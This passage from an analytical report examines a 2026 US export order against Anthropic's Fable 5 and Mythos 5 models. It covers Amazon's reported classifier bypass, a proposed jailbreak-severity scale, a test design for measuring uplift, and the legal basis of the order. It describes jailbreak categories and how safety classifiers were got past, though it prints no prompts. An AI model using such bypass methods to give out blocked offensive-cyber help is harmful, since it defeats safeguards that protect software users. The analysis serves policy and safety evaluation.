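Anthropic's main technical argument is that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get. On June 12 it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic gave more detail on June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon:

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
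| --- | --- |
| Identified the vulnerabilities | "Many", including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrated an exploit for one of them | All eight tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model from the previous year, so the demonstration can't have been difficult. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.7, so a US export order can't withdraw it. An attacker could have gotten the same help from either model without using Fable 5.

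Fable 5 normally hands a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so a bypass is only useful to an attacker if it produces something better than Opus 4.8 would. According to Anthropic, the bypass produced nothing better in Amazon's examples.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a large stake in the result. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, what hints the testers gave or how often the models failed. Those details matter because it's far easier to write an exploit when someone has already pointed out the flaw. Anthropic is also vaguer about which models could find the flaws than about which could demonstrate the exploit, and it doesn't say whether a small model such as Haiku 4.5 found them.

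According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model, but her post doesn't say how the results compared. The public would have learned more from those results, published without the prompts, than from most of what either side said that month.

Even with these gaps, Anthropic is probably right about the examples. It named specific rival models, and anyone at Amazon or in the government with the report could check the claim in an afternoon. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with the technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

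A more basic limit of the comparison is that it covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to ask for. A task that all eight models can do is too easy to show how capable the strongest one is. The officials feared what someone might do with the same technique on harder code, and this evidence doesn't rule that out.

### The open letter

Stamos organised an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which he and other security professionals sent to Lutnick and Cairncross on June 14. When SC Media reported on it, 126 people had signed, including at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security. Axios counted nearly 150 signatories by June 16, the highest figure in the press. They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the NSA.

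U.S. cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*). They said the finding amounted to secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could do the same. They also wanted any future restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to go no further than public safety required.

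The letter is weaker evidence about the bypass than the names on it suggest. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. They knew its contents from her, from Anthropic and from whatever Stamos had learned, so the letter doesn't represent 150 separate assessments. The signatories are a much better authority on what defenders lost when the models went offline.

The letter also claims that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which Anthropic's own figures contradict. The claim may be nearly true of finding known flaws, where Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests. But it is badly wrong about building exploits, where Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting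 vulnerabilities.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security professional who opposed the order, criticised some of the letter's signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat, SC Media reported. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because only Glasswing members had access.

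The signatories didn't need the claim, because the bypass could be minor even if the underlying model was uniquely dangerous, which is Anthropic's position.

### What the government tested

Almost none of the government's own evidence is public. The official who said the government had run its own tests did not describe the models, the code or the results.

The secret material may be worse than anything Moussouris or Anthropic has described. Several other companies had also called officials, and CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. If one of them had found something more dangerous, the public argument over Amazon's report would be about the wrong document. But in its June 30 account, written after two weeks of joint review, Anthropic still named only Amazon's report as leading to the order.

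Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department on June 18 for information including its technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. On June 26, the severity of the bypass was still in dispute, according to Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

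Axios reported on June 27 that some agencies had concluded Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The two sides also used "jailbreak" to mean very different things. In its June 30 post, Anthropic explains the difference by describing how it sets its classifiers.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. If it drew the line exactly where danger begins, every small mistake would let something dangerous through. It calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests the safety margin. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model, which is why security workers joked on launch day about how little it would help them with.

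The classifiers block requests within a safety margin around dangerous ones, so a user who gets past them has not necessarily obtained dangerous help. Anthropic divides jailbreaks by how far the user gets. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request falls within the safety margin or only slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives the user one kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gives a whole class of it.

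Anthropic classifies Amazon's bypass as minor. Sacks described it as a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's full hacking abilities, which is closer to a universal jailbreak. No published evidence indicates that the bypass was universal.

It is a closer call than Anthropic admits whether the bypass was minor or narrow and harmful. In early July Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low risk. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits those two categories. But Anthropic classes exploit development as high risk and says in the list that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The rule on exploits has no exception for what other models can already do.

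The single demonstration in Amazon's report looks like something Fable 5 should have refused under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic has a good argument that the exploit endangers no one because Haiku 4.5 can write it too, but Amazon's researchers still had a real safeguard failure to report.

Anthropic's broader statement, that all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, is harder to accept. Judging by the descriptions in its own System Card, the jailbreaks from the UK institute and Trajectory Labs both went further than Amazon's bypass. Anyone could read about them on June 9, but neither led to an order. This suggests that how a finding reached officials mattered more than how serious it was, though it doesn't show that they were wrong to worry about Fable 5.

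### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic's July document also contains a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which the company has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four criteria and add up the results. The author produced the ratings below by applying those criteria to the published facts, and they are not scores from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

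| Criterion | What it measures | Published facts about Amazon's bypass | Author's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other public models found the same flaws, and all eight tested reproduced the exploit | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It worked on several flaws but produced only one exploit, with no sign of later attack stages | Low |
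| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The wording was simple, but people had to do several stages by hand | Medium |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It was simple enough to guess, and the press had described it by June 15 | High |

Under the draft rules, if a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the first row, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to discover or use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

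The score of zero is less certain than it looks. If the bypass gave even a small advantage over other models, the remaining three criteria would count, and discoverability would raise the total. Anthropic's scale also lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's severity level when no quick fix exists, whereas Moussouris thought the lack of a fix showed how harmless the behaviour was.

This scale is open to the objection that Anthropic proposed it after the dispute and that its most powerful rule matches the company's main argument. But Hayum proposed four criteria on June 26, before Anthropic published its scale, and they lead to a similar assessment. They are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can reproduce the technique, and whether it still works over a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.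 Hayum also rates abilities that are already available elsewhere as low in severity.

Hayum's last criterion, depth, is a useful addition to Anthropic's list, which has no direct equivalent. A model that answers one question about a flaw is much less dangerous than one that will carry out an attack for hours without help. According to Moussouris, people did much of the work of joining Amazon's results together, so the bypass would probably score low on depth too.

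### What a decisive test would compare

The ratings above describe what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. To find out what an attacker could have got, testers would need harder code, with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but other public models can't. They would then compare four setups, with the same tools, the same time and the same amount of human help:

- Fable 5 with the bypass
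- Fable 5 with ordinary requests
- Mythos 5, to show the most that any bypass could unlock
- the best other models available to the public, such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7

Anthropic's Firefox test has a wide enough range to show how much the bypass would have helped attackers. If Fable 5 with the bypass produced working exploits in about 9% of attempts, as Opus 4.8 did, the technique would have given attackers almost nothing new. If its rate was anywhere near Mythos 5's 88%, the officials would have been right to be alarmed, however harmless Amazon's own examples were.

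The testers would also have to try variations on the technique, because real attackers wouldn't stop at the first wording. They would need to include some flaws that became public only after the models were trained, so that no model could repeat an answer from its training data. Hayum recommends a similar, permanent arrangement in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and try them on models from across the industry.

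It isn't clear whether anyone ran a test like this on Amazon's bypass. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but doesn't say whether it tried the technique on difficult targets or was describing only the examples in the report. CAISI's researchers later tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought very highly of them. But that opinion was about the safeguards as a whole, and doesn't establish how much this one technique could have unlocked before Anthropic blocked it.

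## What the letter required and why everyone lost access

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement so broad that Anthropic saw no way to keep serving even Americans. He did not order the company to repair the bypass or to take any model offline.

The Commerce Department doesn't publish letters like this. Until Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, the public knew the terms only from Anthropic's summary and from leaks to reporters, and some early accounts got details wrong.

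Lutnick's letter was what lawyers call an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. These letters come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers export controls. BIS can impose the requirement at once, without the public comment period normally needed for a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, usually to restrict sales to specific buyers. A chip company can comply by not shipping to those buyers, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign buyer and to many people living in the United States.

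### The terms

The central sentence, which News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reprints from Bloomberg, begins "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic had to do this before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including "deemed" exports and reexports. These terms come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS administers. Cyber Security News (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, matches most of them to the relevant rules:

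- An export means sending or taking the model out of the United States in any manner.
- A reexport means sending it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer means passing it on within a single foreign country. Axios called this a "domestic transfer", which could wrongly suggest that Americans needed a licence to share the model with each other at home.
- A deemed export means releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.
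- A deemed reexport happens abroad, for example when a company in London releases a controlled item to an employee from a third country.

The licence requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The destination clause covers an American working in Paris, and the "foreign person" clause covers a French citizen on a work visa in Chicago. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentioned only foreign nationals, which leaves out Americans abroad.

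"Foreign national" is also too broad a term for the people covered inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents (green card holders). Albergotti's report that the administration had limited the models to US citizens is wrong for the same reason. A company generally counts as foreign if it isn't incorporated in the United States.

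Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's online portal, mentioning the letter in a box for additional information. But an individually validated licence normally covers a particular transaction with a particular recipient, which suits a shipment of chips much better than a service released, by Anthropic's count, to hundreds of millions of people.

Granting a licence could also involve more departments than imposing the requirement had. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global. Those departments do review licence applications, so one from Anthropic could have gone to the Pentagon, which was still fighting the company in court.

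Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The first press account had mentioned only financial and civil penalties. The threat of prosecution made it much riskier for Anthropic to guess which users were foreign.

The requirement had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. On June 18, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to rescind it, how long that would take and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their questions suggest that the letter set no test for Anthropic to pass.

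### The missing explanation

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and lawyers dispute whether either supports the order. The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorises the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an EAR rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

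That second provision explains why press reports seem to conflict. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models. He named the kind of risk the rule requires but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review points out that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

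Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from the letter what fix, if any, would satisfy the government. It had to find out by talking to officials, who didn't all want the same thing.

Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's Jassy had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this kind of assessment belonged at CAISI, another part of the department. His testimony shows that officials thought wide access to the models was risky, but he didn't say what they had seen Fable 5 do.

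### From a licence requirement to a shutdown

The sentence Bloomberg quoted is about exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" and doesn't mention using them. The difference matters because people who use Claude never receive a copy of the model. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the servers that run it.

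On a narrow reading of the order, which was at least arguable, Anthropic could have kept the weights in the country and away from its foreign staff, and left the public service running for almost every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

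But Lutnick reportedly ruled it out that same evening. Amodei told him, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a post by the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*. The US official who spoke to Axios described the exchange similarly. If Anthropic had kept the service running, it would have risked prosecution while relying on a legal theory that the commerce secretary had just rejected.

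Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is literally true, because the letter did not bar Americans in the US from using them, and Anthropic could in principle have tried to keep serving those users.

Anthropic would still have had great trouble blocking only foreign users. Online companies often restrict whole countries, and Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products inside China. But an internet or billing address can only suggest where someone is, not their citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic couldn't have used location to distinguish a French engineer visiting Chicago from an American living there. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough, because many people with foreign passports are permanent residents and could lawfully use the models, so Anthropic would have needed to check immigration papers as well.

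Even a check that caught 99% of foreign persons would have left the company at legal risk. If 10 million of them had tried to use Fable 5, 100,000 would have gotten through, and the government could have treated each person's access as an unlicensed export.

Many people also used the models without ever logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, lists some of the routes:

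- programming interfaces, or APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model
- tools that employers build for their own staff
- autonomous agents and other automated workflows
- managed services and outside platforms, such as cloud providers that resell access

In all of these, Anthropic deals with the account holder and may never learn who is typing. The account holder may not know who is using a particular model either, since some tools switch automatically to the newest one. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for alternative model names and fallback settings that still pointed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To keep foreign users out, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check nationality too, in software that Anthropic didn't control.

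Anthropic's case for cutting off everyone was weaker for Mythos 5, because it knew which organisations had that model. It could have asked the American ones to promise in writing that only citizens and permanent residents in the United States would use it. But their security teams may well have included people on visas, and Anthropic couldn't have collected reliable promises that Friday evening. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic's position was that it couldn't feasibly block only foreign persons "on short notice". That is convincing for June 12, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could never have built a service for Americans only, particularly for Mythos 5.

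### Five users

The table below applies the letter to five invented users. It assumes that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, which is how Anthropic applied the letter.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US citizen at home in Ohio | No | The user is neither abroad nor a foreign person |
| An Indian citizen with a green card, living in Texas | No | Permanent residents aren't foreign persons |
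| An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | Access is a deemed export to the engineer's home country |
| A British company in London | Yes | The company is foreign and the model would go abroad |
| A US software firm with staff in Ohio and Toronto | For some of the staff | The Toronto office is abroad, and anyone in Ohio on a work visa is a foreign person |

All five lost access on June 12. The first two lost it only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from the others. If the citizen from Ohio had flown to London and opened Claude there, Anthropic would have needed a licence too. It would still have needed one if the British company had given the work to an American employee in its London office, because the model would have gone abroad and to a foreign company.

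The software firm is the hardest case, and a common one. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, was in roughly this position and sued the government later in June. To keep Fable 5 for its eligible American staff, such a firm would have had to separate them from everyone else in every tool that called the model. A single shared coding assistant that sent requests from both offices to Fable 5 could have broken the rule. Anthropic could not tell which customers had separated their staff this way.

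Rozenshtein noted that controls on the models could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Export law most clearly covers staff who handle the weights because, unlike customers, they can reach the model itself, so the part of the order with the firmest legal basis was also the part most likely to slow down a repair.

The June 26 letter, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". That exemption confirms that the government had meant the requirement to cover them. For two weeks, Anthropic had needed a licence to let some of its own staff work with its strongest model.

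### The models that stayed available

Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable model the company still offered to the public. Fable 5 users had already encountered Opus 4.8 when their requests were blocked, but businesses couldn't always switch immediately. Greenberg Traurig warned them to check their promises to customers, their data rules and any industry regulations before sending work to a different model.

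Read literally, Anthropic's assurance also covered Claude Mythos Preview, the older model from April. Lutnick identified the controlled items as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", although his shorter phrase, "the Mythos or Fable models", could possibly include Mythos Preview. If Glasswing's foreign members kept Mythos Preview, the letter did not restrict the access that had started the dispute.

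## Whether export control law covers access to an AI model

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power it used on June 12. The wording of the law gives Commerce a good claim to control who may hold the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but a much weaker claim to control who may send the models questions. Commerce has little support for applying a rule about hostile military intelligence services to every foreigner.

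Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the order's legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter's text came out, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Lutnick named two authorities in the letter but didn't explain how they applied, so most of the detailed arguments for the government come from outside lawyers.

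### The provision on emerging technology

Lutnick's first authority was a provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), under which the commerce secretary sets export controls on certain new technologies. He may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which fairly describes the letter he sent to Anthropic. Congress evidently expected Commerce to use private notices for new technologies, and it didn't limit those notices to particular countries.

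The power covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which is a problem for the government. Subsection (a) sets up a standing process, led by the president, in which several departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must "include a notice and comment period" so that the public can respond. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's guide from the month after the act passed, describes the process as a regular one involving several agencies.

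Commerce began this work in November 2018, when it asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and listed 14 categories of interest, as Ambrose (2018) reported. The request did not itself identify any emerging technologies. No published account of the June 12 letter mentions a finding that covers Mythos 5 or similar models, and a model released three days earlier could hardly have had its own comment period.

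The government could argue that an earlier, broader finding about AI was enough, if there was one. It could also argue that interim controls are meant for the period before the process finishes. That makes some sense, because a control that has to wait for public comment isn't much use in an emergency. But the sentence Lutnick relied on ties interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified.

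Two other parts of § 4817 raise legal problems for the order. When the secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who might use the technology for what. It's hard to see how he did that in an order covering every destination and every foreign person. The section also bars him from controlling anything described in § 1702(b), a provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. That provision protects "informational materials", among other things.

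Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a limit that applies to sanctions but not to the EAR. This is right about the EAR in general, but § 4817 applies the same limit to any control that relies on that section. By citing § 4817, Lutnick gave challengers an argument they wouldn't have had against an order based only on the military-intelligence rule.

The factors the agencies must consider also bear on the dispute over how much the bypass mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when to control a model. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it can treat a dangerous ability as sufficient reason for control, regardless of who else has it. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and notes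 that this approach is also much easier to administer.

Subsection (a) is closer to the first approach, because it requires agencies to consider foreign development and whether controls would work. Anthropic's point that people could get the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7 would have been directly relevant under that subsection, but it matters less under Lutnick's other authority.

### The rule on military intelligence

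The second authority is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which BIS publishes as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item the EAR covers, but only because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a further group that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

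This power was much more convenient for Commerce than § 4817 because it requires no earlier finding or public comment and can apply to items that aren't on any control list.

The definitions are narrow, though. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Other government spy agencies come under a separate rule. A military-intelligence end use is work such as developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items to support one of those organisations. Using Fable 5 to break into a foreign bank wouldn't obviously count, although the rule would still apply if the customer were the GRU.

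To stretch this rule into a worldwide requirement, the government would have to rely on the word "diversion". A GRU officer who wanted to use Fable 5 could hide behind a front company in Dubai, a rented server in Germany or somebody else's login. If Anthropic can't tell who is behind an account, any foreign account carries some risk of diversion to someone like him. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had a factual basis for seeing an unacceptable risk, given reports of the models' hacking abilities.

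But the same firm says that using the rule against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, is "without precedent". The diversion argument is also too broad. The GRU can steal a login in Ohio as easily as one in Toronto, so the argument would also apply to Americans, whom export law doesn't restrict in this way. It would also cover most online software that a spy might find useful.

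The licensing policy is another sign that the rule was never meant for the general public. BIS reviews licence applications under § 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", which makes sense for the GRU but not for a British hospital. Anthropic's only formal way to restore access for its foreign customers was therefore to apply for licences that BIS would probably refuse.

Commerce had a better tool for keeping hostile intelligence services away from the models. ECRA also covers certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, including work for foreign military intelligence. BIS's 2021 rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* created the military-intelligence restrictions, which apply even when the EAR doesn't cover the item. Commerce could probably have used them to forbid Anthropic to serve these organisations, without having to show that anyone had exported a model.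 But Lutnick reportedly wanted Fable 5 off the market, and the restrictions would not have achieved that.

Lutnick cited both § 4817, which has no country limit but applies only to technology the agencies have identified, and § 744.22, which concerns particular countries but doesn't require that identification. It isn't obvious that either provision can make up for the other's limit.

### Whether a model is "technology"

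Both authorities assume that the models are things export law can control. The law covers physical goods, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, while the EAR uses "required" instead of "necessary".

Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before classed an AI model as technology separate from its weights or source code. The firm adds that Lutnick didn't say which controlled items the models are needed to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and didn't refer to AI.

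It helps to separate the things that the word "model" can refer to, because the government's case is very different for each:

| What the government might control | Who gets it | Argument for control | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Some Anthropic staff | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the whole model | Customers never receive them |
| A particular answer | The person who asked | It may contain controlled technical information | Most answers don't, and the letter didn't single any out |
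| Remote use of the model | Every customer | It gives people the model's abilities, and heavy use may let them copy it | BIS has long said that using software in the cloud isn't an export |

Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export control law. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and didn't enforce it. That left no listed category for the weights of Mythos 5, but § 744.22 doesn't require one. Commerce could very likely have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad or giving foreign employees direct access to them.

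If the government called the models software instead, it would avoid the question of what they are "necessary" for but create new problems. Section 4817(b)(1) is about technology, so software might fall outside it. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. Programmers don't write model weights by hand and can't simply read them, so the weights look more like object code.

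### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If a Canadian developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to review some code, the answer crosses the border, but the model stays on a server in the United States. If the developer is in Ohio on a work visa, nothing leaves the country, so the government has to treat the exchange as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

According to a Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 final rule that briefly seeing an item, or having theoretical or potential access to technology, isn't necessarily a "release," because it may not reveal the technology itself. Someone can use Fable 5 without learning its weights. The essay concludes that if answering a prompt isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict the access of foreign nationals inside the United States.

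The government's earlier advice on cloud computing is also against it. In three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions about the rules, BIS took a consistent line:

- **January 2009.** A company had asked about renting out computing power to customers who store data or run programs on it. BIS (2009) was replying to a request from the previous October. The opinion, as DeButts (2014) summarises it, was that the EAR doesn't cover this service as long as the provider doesn't export controlled software or technology.
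- **January 2011.** BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, an index of such letters, lists this one as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". It dealt with the foreign staff of a cloud provider. They were no problem, in the summary that Burns (2013) gave to a meeting of research universities, because the provider isn't the exporter.
- **November 2014.** This opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation. BIS (2014) considered an online store whose customers use an application and all its features in the cloud without ever downloading it. According to DeButts, BIS confirmed that letting people use export-controlled software only in the cloud doesn't export that software to them.

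Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. A company that followed them would have concluded that it could sell access to Fable 5 abroad without a licence.

BIS's answers about cloud computing don't settle whether export control law covers access to an AI model. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) warned that the two answers issued by then dealt with a limited range of situations. The customers in the 2009 answer supplied their own programs or data, while Fable 5 writes new technical material that the customer didn't have. BIS also made that answer conditional on the provider not exporting controlled technology, which leaves room to argue that some of a model's responses are exports of controlled technology.

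A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending as of June 30, according to Mayer Brown. The firm and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access.

That is decent evidence of what people in Washington believed five months before the order, but a weaker legal argument. Only one chamber had passed the bill, and legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Judges are often wary of interpreting an old statute through a new bill that hasn't become law. The 2014 opinion is better evidence because in it the agency that administers the rules addressed almost the same question.

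Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". The Treasury acts under a different statute, IEEPA, which lets the government control many kinds of "transactions" and not only exports. Lutnick didn't cite IEEPA, and switching to it would have created other difficulties, including its full protection for informational materials and its lack of any equivalent to an is-informed letter.

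### Dangerous answers and copied models

The government can make a better case than the one in its letter. Writing as an export attorney, Loveless (2026) says in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials thought a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Loveless calls the government's case persuasive. ECRA also gives the president broad authority over exports, and judges tend to defer to officials about foreign threats.

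The most promising argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. An American engineer who emails controlled technical instructions to someone in Tehran has exported technology, and it would be odd if the same instructions stopped being technology because a model wrote them. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' outputs could count as information necessary to develop or use items that the EAR already covers, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. This argument also avoids the difficulty about release, because the user receives the answer.

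This argument would justify a much smaller order than the one Lutnick sent. Fable 5 also helped people write legal documents and fix websites, and no one thinks those answers are controlled technology. To block them as well, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The argument fits Mythos 5 better, because that model had no cybersecurity classifiers and people used it to find and exploit software flaws.

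The text of the letter also fits this theory poorly. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models, and Harvard Law Review points out that he didn't mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. An answer that nobody has requested yet also closely resembles the "potential access" that BIS said in 2016 was not a release.

The government could also argue that remote access slowly gives away the model itself through distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. This is probably the government's best answer to the point that customers never see the weights. It draws on Anthropic's own repeated complaints that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, distill Claude.

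Harvard Law Review replies with the object-code exclusion. The EAR doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with slow and difficult work, turn it back into something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of similarly laborious copying shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export either.

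The comparison is good but incomplete, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. Sending controlled object code to another country can still require a licence. Distillation is also a known commercial practice. Still, a distilled model imitates only some of the original's abilities, and its developer doesn't get the original's weights. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, and a single question from a hospital in Leeds isn't a step towards it. A limit on suspicious bulk use would address the concern far better, and Fable 5 already had classifiers meant to catch attempts to copy it.

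### Published software and free speech

Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts software that its owner has published. Harvard Law Review says this exemption could plausibly cover Fable 5, because Anthropic had made the model available to the public. It doesn't cover Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

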